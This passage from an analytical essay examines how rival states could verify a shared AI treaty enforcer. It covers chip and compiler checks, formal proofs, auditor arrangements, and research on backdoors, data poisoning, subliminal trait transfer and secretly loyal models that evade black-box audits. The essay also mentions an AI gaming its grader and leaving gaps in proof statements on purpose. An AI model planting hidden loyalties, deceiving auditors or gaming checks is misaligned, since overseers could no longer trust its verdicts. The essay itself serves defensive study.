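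Brotz recommends testing every functional comparison this way, by planting known changes and counting how many the inspectors find and how often they raise a false alarm. By that standard, the result is encouraging for simple parts, such as the chip in a power meter, but less so for an AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and much finer features, so people would have to examine a huge number of spots even if the rate of false alarms were low. The images would also miss the chemical changes to transistors that Philippe and colleagues warned about.

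Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so A and B would have to examine a random sample and use the rest. They would also have to check the approved layout against the circuit's intended function, because a chip that matches a corrupted layout is still corrupted.

Buying ordinary equipment from a shop does not remove the problem. By Brotz's rule, equipment counts as coming from the last party to have sole control of it. If B buys a server and keeps it until A's inspectors arrive, A has to treat the server as coming from B.

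### A small program that checks large proofs

Even if the compiler and chip are trustworthy, A and B have to check whether the source code does what they agreed on. For some parts of the enforcer, a mathematical proof could replace much of the work of reading the code. Suppose the specification allows the power switch to open only when A and B have both signed the order. Programmers can write this rule in a formal language and prove that the code satisfies it.

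In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. Checking the steps is mechanical, so a fairly small program can do it, even though finding them may take great ingenuity. In Lean, a widely used system for formal proofs, that program is called the kernel. The kernel will reject a faulty step even if the much larger software that helps people and AIs find proofs is full of mistakes. So A does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, and could accept one from an AI that B had trained or from a model that nobody understood.

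Mathematicians already receive proofs of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed the proof checker Lean. Someone who distrusts OpenAI or cannot follow the argument can run Lean and see that the steps are valid.

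That person still has to read the statement that Lean checked, including its definitions. Suppose the formal definition of a polyhedron had accidentally allowed shapes made of two separate pieces. No path of edges would join a corner of one piece to a corner of the other, so a proof of a few lines could refute the conjecture as formalized. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the original conjecture would remain unresolved.

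The rule that the power switch opens only when both parties have signed has this kind of gap, because a switch that never opens also satisfies it. A and B would need a second statement, that the switch opens within a set time once both signatures arrive. An AI that wrote the statements and the proofs could leave such a gap on purpose, so people from both sides should write the statements or at least read them carefully.

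A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. Wheeler used a theorem-proving program to produce the formal proofs behind double-compiling. When his GCC files failed to match, the logic was still sound, but the proofs did not apply because they assumed that the build process recompiled everything, and it had not. Similarly, a proof that the enforcer correctly adds up power readings assumes that the readings are true, and B could make them false by bypassing the meter.

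The first obstacle to proving that the model at the centre of the enforcer judges fairly is defining fairness formally. Treating like cases alike has no agreed formal definition, because it depends on which differences between cases matter. A and B will have to test the model for fairness, though they can hope to prove things about the switch, the signature checks and the arithmetic.

The kernel also needs a compiler and a chip, so the regress remains. But the kernel is small enough that A and B can each write their own, in different programming languages, and run it on their own computers. An AI that found a bug in one kernel would then have to get the same proof past the other.

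### Why a tenth checker adds so little

Two kernels, two compilers or two teams of inspectors can still share a common cause of failure, which limits what extra checkers can add.

Suppose n checkers examine the enforcer. Each has a probability p of being compromised on its own, and there is also a probability c that a common cause has compromised all of them. If the common cause is present, every check fails. If it is absent, which has a probability of 1 − c, every checker would have to be compromised separately, and the chance of that is pⁿ. The total probability that all the checks fail is therefore

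c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

If p is 10 per cent and c is 2 per cent, three checkers leave a risk of about 2.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability for an enforcer.

| Number of checkers | Risk with no common cause | Risk if c is 2% | Risk if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.80% | 10.90% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 1.10% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 2.00% | 1.00% |

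A second checker is well worth having, but going from three to ten lowers the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because the risk can never fall below the common-cause risk, c. Halving c helps more, since two checkers with a c of 1 per cent are slightly safer than any number with a c of 2 per cent.

Separately written programs can share flaws even without a saboteur. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers work from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some parts of the specification were hard for everyone. Wheeler argues that this only slightly weakens the case for double-compiling. Two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying flaw by accident, and only one piece of source code has to compile correctly, whereas Knight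 and Leveson tried a million inputs. His argument is convincing for Thompson's attack, but double-compiling does not protect A and B from a misunderstanding that their engineers share about what the enforcer should do.

A and B can reduce c by choosing checkers with as little in common as possible. Wheeler suggests using a much older operating system and a different type of processor. A computer that has been in a locked museum case since 1990 can hardly contain a flaw aimed at software from 2026. Two new compilers would be less independent than they looked if both states had asked the same AI model to write them, or if both ran on chips from the same factory. An engineer with access to both would also be a common cause, and comparing files would not reveal whom that engineer worked for.

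## Choosing the builders and the auditors

A and B also have to decide who will build the enforcer and who will inspect it. One side could build it while the other inspects it, a neutral outsider could build it, both sides could build it together, or each could build its own and compare the results.

### Four ways to divide the building

If party A builds the enforcer and party B checks it, A can hide a fault anywhere, and only B has a reason to look for it. B has to search the whole system, as Britain had to with Huawei's equipment. B can cheat too, by inventing faults to delay the enforcer or by stealing A's training methods during the inspection. A could expose invented faults by making B demonstrate each one on a copy of the system, but it would probably not notice the theft.

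A neutral outsider might cheat for its own benefit, or for anyone who has secretly bought or infiltrated it, including A or B. Both states have a reason to look for faults, but neither saw the work done, and each may check less carefully because the other has not complained.

When A and B build the enforcer together, engineers from either side could slip in a fault, and their counterparts would have to notice it. Leskelä's argument that equal builders keep each other honest depends on the counterparts noticing. If a backdoor turns up later, each side can blame the other. A and B could make blame easier to assign by requiring an engineer from each side to sign every change.

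If each state builds its own enforcer, the two systems can judge the same cases from the same measurements. How much a state can gain by cheating depends on how the two states combine the verdicts. If either system can order a shutdown alone, a state can build one that convicts its rival, and if both must agree, it can build one that never convicts its builder. Simmons's two signatures on a seismic record have the same weakness as requiring agreement, since either side can withhold its signature.

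A and B would therefore have to send disagreements to people. Suppose each system wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 10,000 lawful jobs a month, the systems would give different verdicts on about 198, which a panel could review. The disagreements can also reveal bias. If the systems are unbiased and equally accurate, each should be the more lenient one about half the time. Suppose A's system is the more lenient in 18 of 20 disputes about A's own jobs. A split at least that favourable to A would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 times. The panel would know that something was wrong, but not whether A's system was too lenient or B's too harsh. It would also miss a backdoor that A was saving for a single use in a crisis.

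A and B could combine these arrangements. They could train one model together, because training two would cost twice as much. Each could write its own version of the small parts, such as the program that checks signatures before the power switch opens.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and Switzerland's neutrality was part of its appeal. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company.

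The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the American army with a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. In 1951 he agreed with William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and the Americans would compensate him for lost sales. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Three years later the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, through a law firm in Liechtenstein that kept their names out of the records.

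Over the decades more than 120 countries used the machines. The customers included Iran, Argentina's military government, the Vatican, and both India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company of Western ties and never bought from it.

A machine of this kind uses a secret key to generate a long stream of characters that looks random, and combines the stream with the message. The receiver's machine generates the same stream and removes it. The NSA's designs produced streams with hidden regularities, which let codebreakers who knew the design recover messages much faster, sometimes in seconds instead of months. Customers had no reason to suspect this, since every message decrypted correctly. The company also made secure versions for friendly governments, so a customer couldn't rely on another customer's good test result.

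Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, and those who came too close to the truth caused it problems. In 1977 it dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. When Argentina grew suspicious after losing the Falklands War in 1982, the company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who was secretly working with the intelligence services. He said that the Americans had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler but that Argentina's main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

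The secret began to come out in 1992, when Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He had not known about the owners, but after his release he told reporters what he had come to suspect. Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA sold off the business in 2018. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story, drawing on the CIA's and the BND's internal histories. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

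India and Pakistan were in much the same position as A and B would be. They were rivals who bought from the same neutral supplier, and a third country could read both sides' messages although neither rival had corrupted the supplier. A and B should therefore inspect an outside supplier's work as closely as each other's, and find out who owns the supplier. They also need their own experts, since Argentina made the mistake of asking the supplier whether its machines were safe.

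### Who sends the inspectors

States that sign a treaty with a single rival usually inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They distinguished between inspectors the parties send to each other, inspectors from a body the treaty creates, and inspectors from an existing body. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

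The best-known mutual inspections followed the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

These percentages show how often states chose each arrangement, but don't measure how well it worked. Mutual inspection is also easier to organise between two states than among a hundred. For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that relies on continuous remote monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. They want unusual measurements to trigger some inspections automatically, because states tend not to demand an inspection of a suspect with a powerful patron. A and B would readily accuse each other, so false accusations would be a bigger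 risk for them than reluctance to accuse.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most thorough kind of mutual inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. The essay argues that this requires no new technology and that states can already easily steal the companies' secrets. It compares the plan to inspectors counting warheads, but arms control treaties could allow those counts because they reveal little about how a warhead works. An AI company's work logs could teach a competitor how to build its product. This risk matters less for a joint enforcer, whose design both sides already share, than for the companies it watches.

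### ABACC and shared equipment

Argentina and Brazil were once nuclear rivals. Both developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina told Brazil's government about its enrichment programme before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil gave Argentina the same notice in 1987. Their presidents then visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

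At ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and vice versa. Most of them work in their own country's nuclear sector, and ABACC calls them up for particular inspections, during which they answer only to the agency. Two commissioners from each country supervise it. Although a treaty created ABACC, the inspectors at each site still come from the country with the most to fear from a breach. They also know the technology well because they work with it at home.

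This arrangement could fail if both neighbours preferred to overlook a breach, so the IAEA inspects the same sites under an agreement with both countries and ABACC that took effect in 1994. ABACC's findings have not always satisfied the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA argued for months over panels that hid the centrifuges at Resende, a plant that ABACC also inspects. ABACC also had an easier job than an auditor for A and B would have, since the two countries' rivalry had eased before the inspections began.

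To avoid installing two sets of equipment in the same plant, the IAEA shares cameras, seals and measuring instruments with ABACC and with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Under its agreements with them, the inspectorates are to avoid duplicating work, but the IAEA must still make independent measurements and reach its own conclusions. It therefore has to authenticate a shared camera whoever paid for it, control its own copy of the data, and be able to tell whether anyone has opened the camera's housing.

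A and B could share power meters on the same terms. Each would take a signed copy of the signal as close to the sensor as possible, because a fault further along could mislead both. Each would also bring its own meter from time to time, because a shared meter could give both the same false reading.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began letting outside auditors work on their premises in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive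 information.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the reasoning the models write before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for further access. It provides equipment and computing power but pays no fee. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can tell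 the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with a similar right to describe the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

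METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such a report can give a rival firm. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On one measure, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

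A rival that trusts METR can conclude that people with wide access to Anthropic's data believe progress has roughly doubled in speed. It can also see which kinds of evidence are missing, because METR had the right to list them. But it cannot check how METR weighed that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers, so rival firms are among the readers it wanted to keep the evidence from. The rival also cannot tell from the report what Anthropic has done since the investigation ended. A rival will learn nothing directly from Transluce's report on OpenAI about internal-only models, which may be the ones that worry it most.

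The access did uncover something the public could not have known. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

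Publishing that disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence. METR also takes no payment for evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credit, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and share a research centre with some of those companies' employees, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest, because METR cannot answer it by being candid. A and B could answer it by writing the auditors' access into the treaty, so that expelling them would be a breach.

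METR also works with several rivals at once, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. A single evaluator can apply the same standard to every firm, but it can repeat a mistake across all of them, and it is an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they discuss by code name (METR 2026).

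An evaluator in this position acts as a human information barrier. In arms control, the monitor can help design and inspect the barrier, but a rival firm had no say in who examined Anthropic. If the rival nominated one of the evaluators, it would have more reason to believe the report. But Anthropic would worry about what that person might tell the rival, because an evaluator's memory can't be erased by cutting the power, as a device's can.

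### When opposed auditors do better

An auditor from B has a motive to find faults that would hurt B, but also to hide faults that would help B. A neutral auditor has neither motive. The choice between them depends on whom a fault would benefit and how skilled each auditor is.

Suppose A's auditors find 90 per cent of the faults they look for, B's find 40 per cent, and a neutral team finds 70 per cent. Each state's auditors don't report faults that help their own side. A fault planted by a third country hurts both states, so any team that finds it reports it. The table gives the chance that a fault survives, assuming the teams miss faults independently. The last two columns allow for a 20 per cent chance that A has bribed the neutral team to overlook faults that help A.

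| Who benefits from the fault | A's and B's auditors | Honest neutral team | Neutral team A may have bribed | All three, with the same risk of bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| A third country | 6% | 30% | 30% | 2% |

Opposed auditors are best at catching faults that help a third country, because both teams have a reason to look for them. They are bad at catching faults that help A, because only B's weaker team is looking. With these numbers, B would be better off relying on a neutral team than on its own people unless the chance of a bribe exceeded about 43 per cent. Using all three teams is better still, but faults that help A remain almost nine times as likely to survive as faults that help B. B's best remedy is to improve its own team, if necessary by hiring foreigners. If its auditors were as good as A's, a fault that helped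 either side would have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, even with opposed auditors alone.

Skilled auditors will be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap also allows a legal kind of bribery, since an inspector who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods, and A and B could ban inspectors from working for the other side for some years after they leave. If the only check is a neutral team, a single bribe may be enough to corrupt it. Corrupting B's own auditors is usually harder, because A would have to recruit someone B has vetted and still watches.

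Opposed auditors also have a reason to exaggerate, so their accusations need evidence that the other side can reproduce. Their concessions are more believable. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than a Claude model. Praise for o3 is more credible coming from Anthropic's tests than from OpenAI's.

All of these auditors need a definite claim to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. A and B can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on a specification before the auditors arrive. They should also let the auditors watch the training. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model come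 too late for some of the most serious risks, which can arise while a company is still using the model internally.

Shared blind spots are harder to avoid. The 6 per cent in the table depends on A's and B's auditors missing different faults. If B's team missed every fault that A's team missed, the figure would rise to 10 per cent, and B's auditors would add nothing against a third country. This could easily happen if both teams learned from the same papers and used the same software to look inside the model.

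## Finding hidden loyalties in a trained model

The auditors from A and B can each have a complete copy of the enforcer's weights, but they will learn much less from it than they would from source code. A programmer can find the line of source code that compares a training run with the cap, but a model's weights contain no such line. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the model's answers score well, and nobody chooses what any one number is for. If the model has learned a rule about the cap, the rule lies in the combined effect of many weights, so nobody can find it by reading them.

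Kokotajlo and colleagues quote OpenAI's remark that training a model is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. A company can train a model on a written specification, but a model that passes every test might be following the specification only in situations that resemble its training, or only for now, because that serves some other goal. Tests can also miss a hidden loyalty, a concealed tendency to favour one party, if nothing in them triggers it. A simple backdoor needs one particular trigger, such as a string of characters in a job's label, but a loyal model might help the party it favours in many different ways, whenever a case mattered enough.

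### Tests that the other side designed

In a scene from *AI 2027* set in June 2028, an American AI called Safer-4 suspects that China's DeepCent-2 only pretends to share its makers' aims. American diplomats tell the Chinese that the US could prove this if it had DeepCent-2's weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4 that China could run in its own data centres. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The American diplomats ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the discussion makes no progress.

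The Americans' warning about DeepCent-2 is correct, but neither side is being unreasonable. China cannot tell whether the Americans are being honest, because they are rivals who want its most valuable file, and the Americans cannot tell what happened inside China's computers. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that lie detectors would raise the same problem of trust. American officials could repeat their warning under a lie detector, but China would distrust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might have rigged a Chinese one.

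A and B can avoid part of this dispute because they both own the enforcer. Each can take a copy of the weights, write its own tests and run them on computers that the enforcer has never controlled, so neither has to accept the other's results. But this settles the matter only if some test could find what the auditors are looking for, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors.

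### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every sample the bank tries, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

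Formally, such a backdoor consists of two procedures, one that trains the model and produces the key, and one that uses the key to slightly change any input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Efficient means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which covers practically any test people could run on a large model.

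The strength of the result depends on what the auditor can see, and an auditor who can only question the model is the easiest to fool. The company can take any model and add a part that checks whether certain digits of each input form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, the model reverses its answer. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the signing key, so nobody without it can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. If A did this to the enforcer, it could put signatures in the last digits of its power readings, and the enforcer would classify a forbidden run as harmless. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure, but it does not cover an auditor who has the weights and might notice the extra part.

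A second construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but contain a pattern that lets anyone who knows it use the backdoor. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as some about grids of points in many dimensions. It applies to two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

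Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. A dishonest trainer can choose the table so that adding a secret pattern to any input barely changes the output. In an enforcer, this would let A make the record of a forbidden run look almost identical to that of a permitted one. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the trainer had cheated, and the auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Such an auditor could eventually find a pattern with this effect, but honest tables have such patterns too, so finding one would not prove that the trainer had cheated.

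The theorem requires that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much, and developers do not usually build language models that way. Bogdanov and colleagues point to an earlier construction that covers language models. It relies on a method for scrambling programs that is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits, which A and B could forbid.

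Backdoors in image classifiers are closer to practical use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to some of the weights of already trained models and hid it under random noise. On a standard set of images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detection methods did only slightly better than guessing.

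Their proof shows that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise added. But anyone who has the original file can still detect the change. If A and B recorded a hash of the weights when training ended, they would know at once that somebody had changed the weights, though not what the change did. The other constructions also depend on a trainer who can choose the random numbers or alter the model unobserved, and joint training could prevent both.

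### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to remove backdoors from a model without first detecting them. Their method is based on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of sums, scattered at random. To add 23 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 23 + 60, which gives 83. The user then asks for 45 − 60, which gives −15, or 85 after adding 100. Finally, the user asks for 83 + 85, which is 168, so the program returns 68. This is the right answer, and the user never had to ask for 23 + 45. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the majority result. After 101 rounds,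 there is only about a 1 per cent chance that fewer than half were free of errors.

The technique works because it replaces a hard question about one particular sum with several questions about random sums, which the model is unlikely to get wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it remove backdoors when the true answers are close to a fairly simple function, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Verdicts on whether a data centre has broken a treaty are not known to follow such a function, and nobody has shown how to replace one disputed case with several random cases whose verdicts can be combined to give the right one.

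Cruder treatments are less reliable. Adding random noise to the inputs can spoil a trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger one. Further training may disrupt a backdoor, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some models but not in others.

A and B could start by controlling what the enforcer reads. If neither state may write free text for it, neither can hide a password in a job's label. If a trusted circuit rounds the power readings, neither can hide a signature in their last digits. These controls would not stop a trigger made of ordinary events, such as two particular data centres shutting down for maintenance on the same day.

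### Two hundred and fifty documents

A saboteur can also plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means slipping documents into the training data without touching the training process. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. This was meant to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

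Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. In a smaller experiment, the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean data weakened that backdoor, but only slowly.

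Producing gibberish is much simpler than favouring a country, and an enforcer would probably be far larger than 13 billion weights. A subtle loyalty might need more documents. Still, the result makes spot checks of the data look nearly useless. Suppose A and B agree on a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned. If their inspectors read a million at random, they have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250, and they would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

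Software could screen the whole collection, but it would raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, the inspectors would have about 100,000 harmless documents to read along with however many of the 250 poisoned ones it caught. They could instead delete everything it flagged, since losing 100,000 documents out of a billion would hardly matter, but that works only if the software can recognise poisoned documents.

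*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders some hope when a saboteur can influence training only through the labels on the data, which tell the model how to respond to each example. If those examples can teach the model to recognise a trigger, a defender can run the same training on similar examples and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule was easy to plant and to recover, while a cryptographically strong rule could not be planted or recovered.

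However, the defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the saboteur used. If A is saving its backdoor for a crisis, B has no examples. The proof also doesn't cover a saboteur who designs the training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko's result would be most useful after the backdoor had fired, when investigators could search the stored training data for similar documents and work out what else might trigger it.

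### Traits that pass through numbers

Screening can miss poisoned data because the data may look entirely innocent. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They took a model that preferred a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal, then trained a second model on the numbers, and the second model acquired the same preference. This worked when both models were built from the same base model.

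Language models write text in small units called tokens, and a teacher's bias slightly changes how likely it is to choose each one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents evidence that the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different biases would pick different tokens. In some small models, most of the signal may be in how often each number appears rather than in the order of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and the new data still passed on between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference.

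They also tested which similarities between teacher and student matter. For each pairing, they counted the students that named the target animal more often than any comparison student did. The comparison students' teacher had no preference for that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
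| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last row covers 774 students, and chance would rarely have produced more than 229. Unrelated models can therefore pass on a preference, but much more weakly than related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer between two larger models from different families. For example, after training on the OLMo model's numbers, the Qwen model named the cat 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 2.0 per cent. The two results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and could detect effects that a handful of larger ones would not show.

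A and B face a practical danger because developers often train one model on another's output. Suppose the enforcer starts from a base model that A made, and an assistant built on the same base writes thousands of practice cases for it. B's inspectors could read every case and find nothing wrong, even though the cases were passing the assistant's leaning towards A into the enforcer. A preference for owls is much simpler than political loyalty, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way.

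Using unrelated models to write the cases would help, but it might not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to more realistic data and report that it worked whichever model produced the data and whichever model learned from it. It still worked against 11 defences, including having another model paraphrase every example, and it could plant behaviour that appeared only after a password. They found that even a defender who knew exactly how they had made the poisoned data could not filter it out, and they recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

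### What auditors have managed to find

The best evidence that auditors can succeed comes from games in which one team hides something in a model and others look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

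One useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns that people can often name. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that this tool could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. One planted objective and four teams are too few to establish how often such audits succeed, but the result is a good reason for A and B to give both sides' auditors the weights and the data.

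Lamerton and Roger hid something closer to what A and B fear. They trained models of three sizes, with up to 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. The training data also contained many similar conversations in which the model was meant to refuse, either because the user was not extreme or because the action would help someone else. Without those examples, the loyalty extended to similar politicians.

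The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations that should trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations about the relevant politician that contained no extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician. In ordinary conversations, they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

The auditors could only prompt the models. They asked direct questions, wrote the opening words of an answer for the models to complete, and had the models write the user's side of the conversation. None of these fixed tests found the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician it favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. An automated auditor that held whole conversations did no better. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, their best result was 17 per cent, or about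 five answers out of 30.

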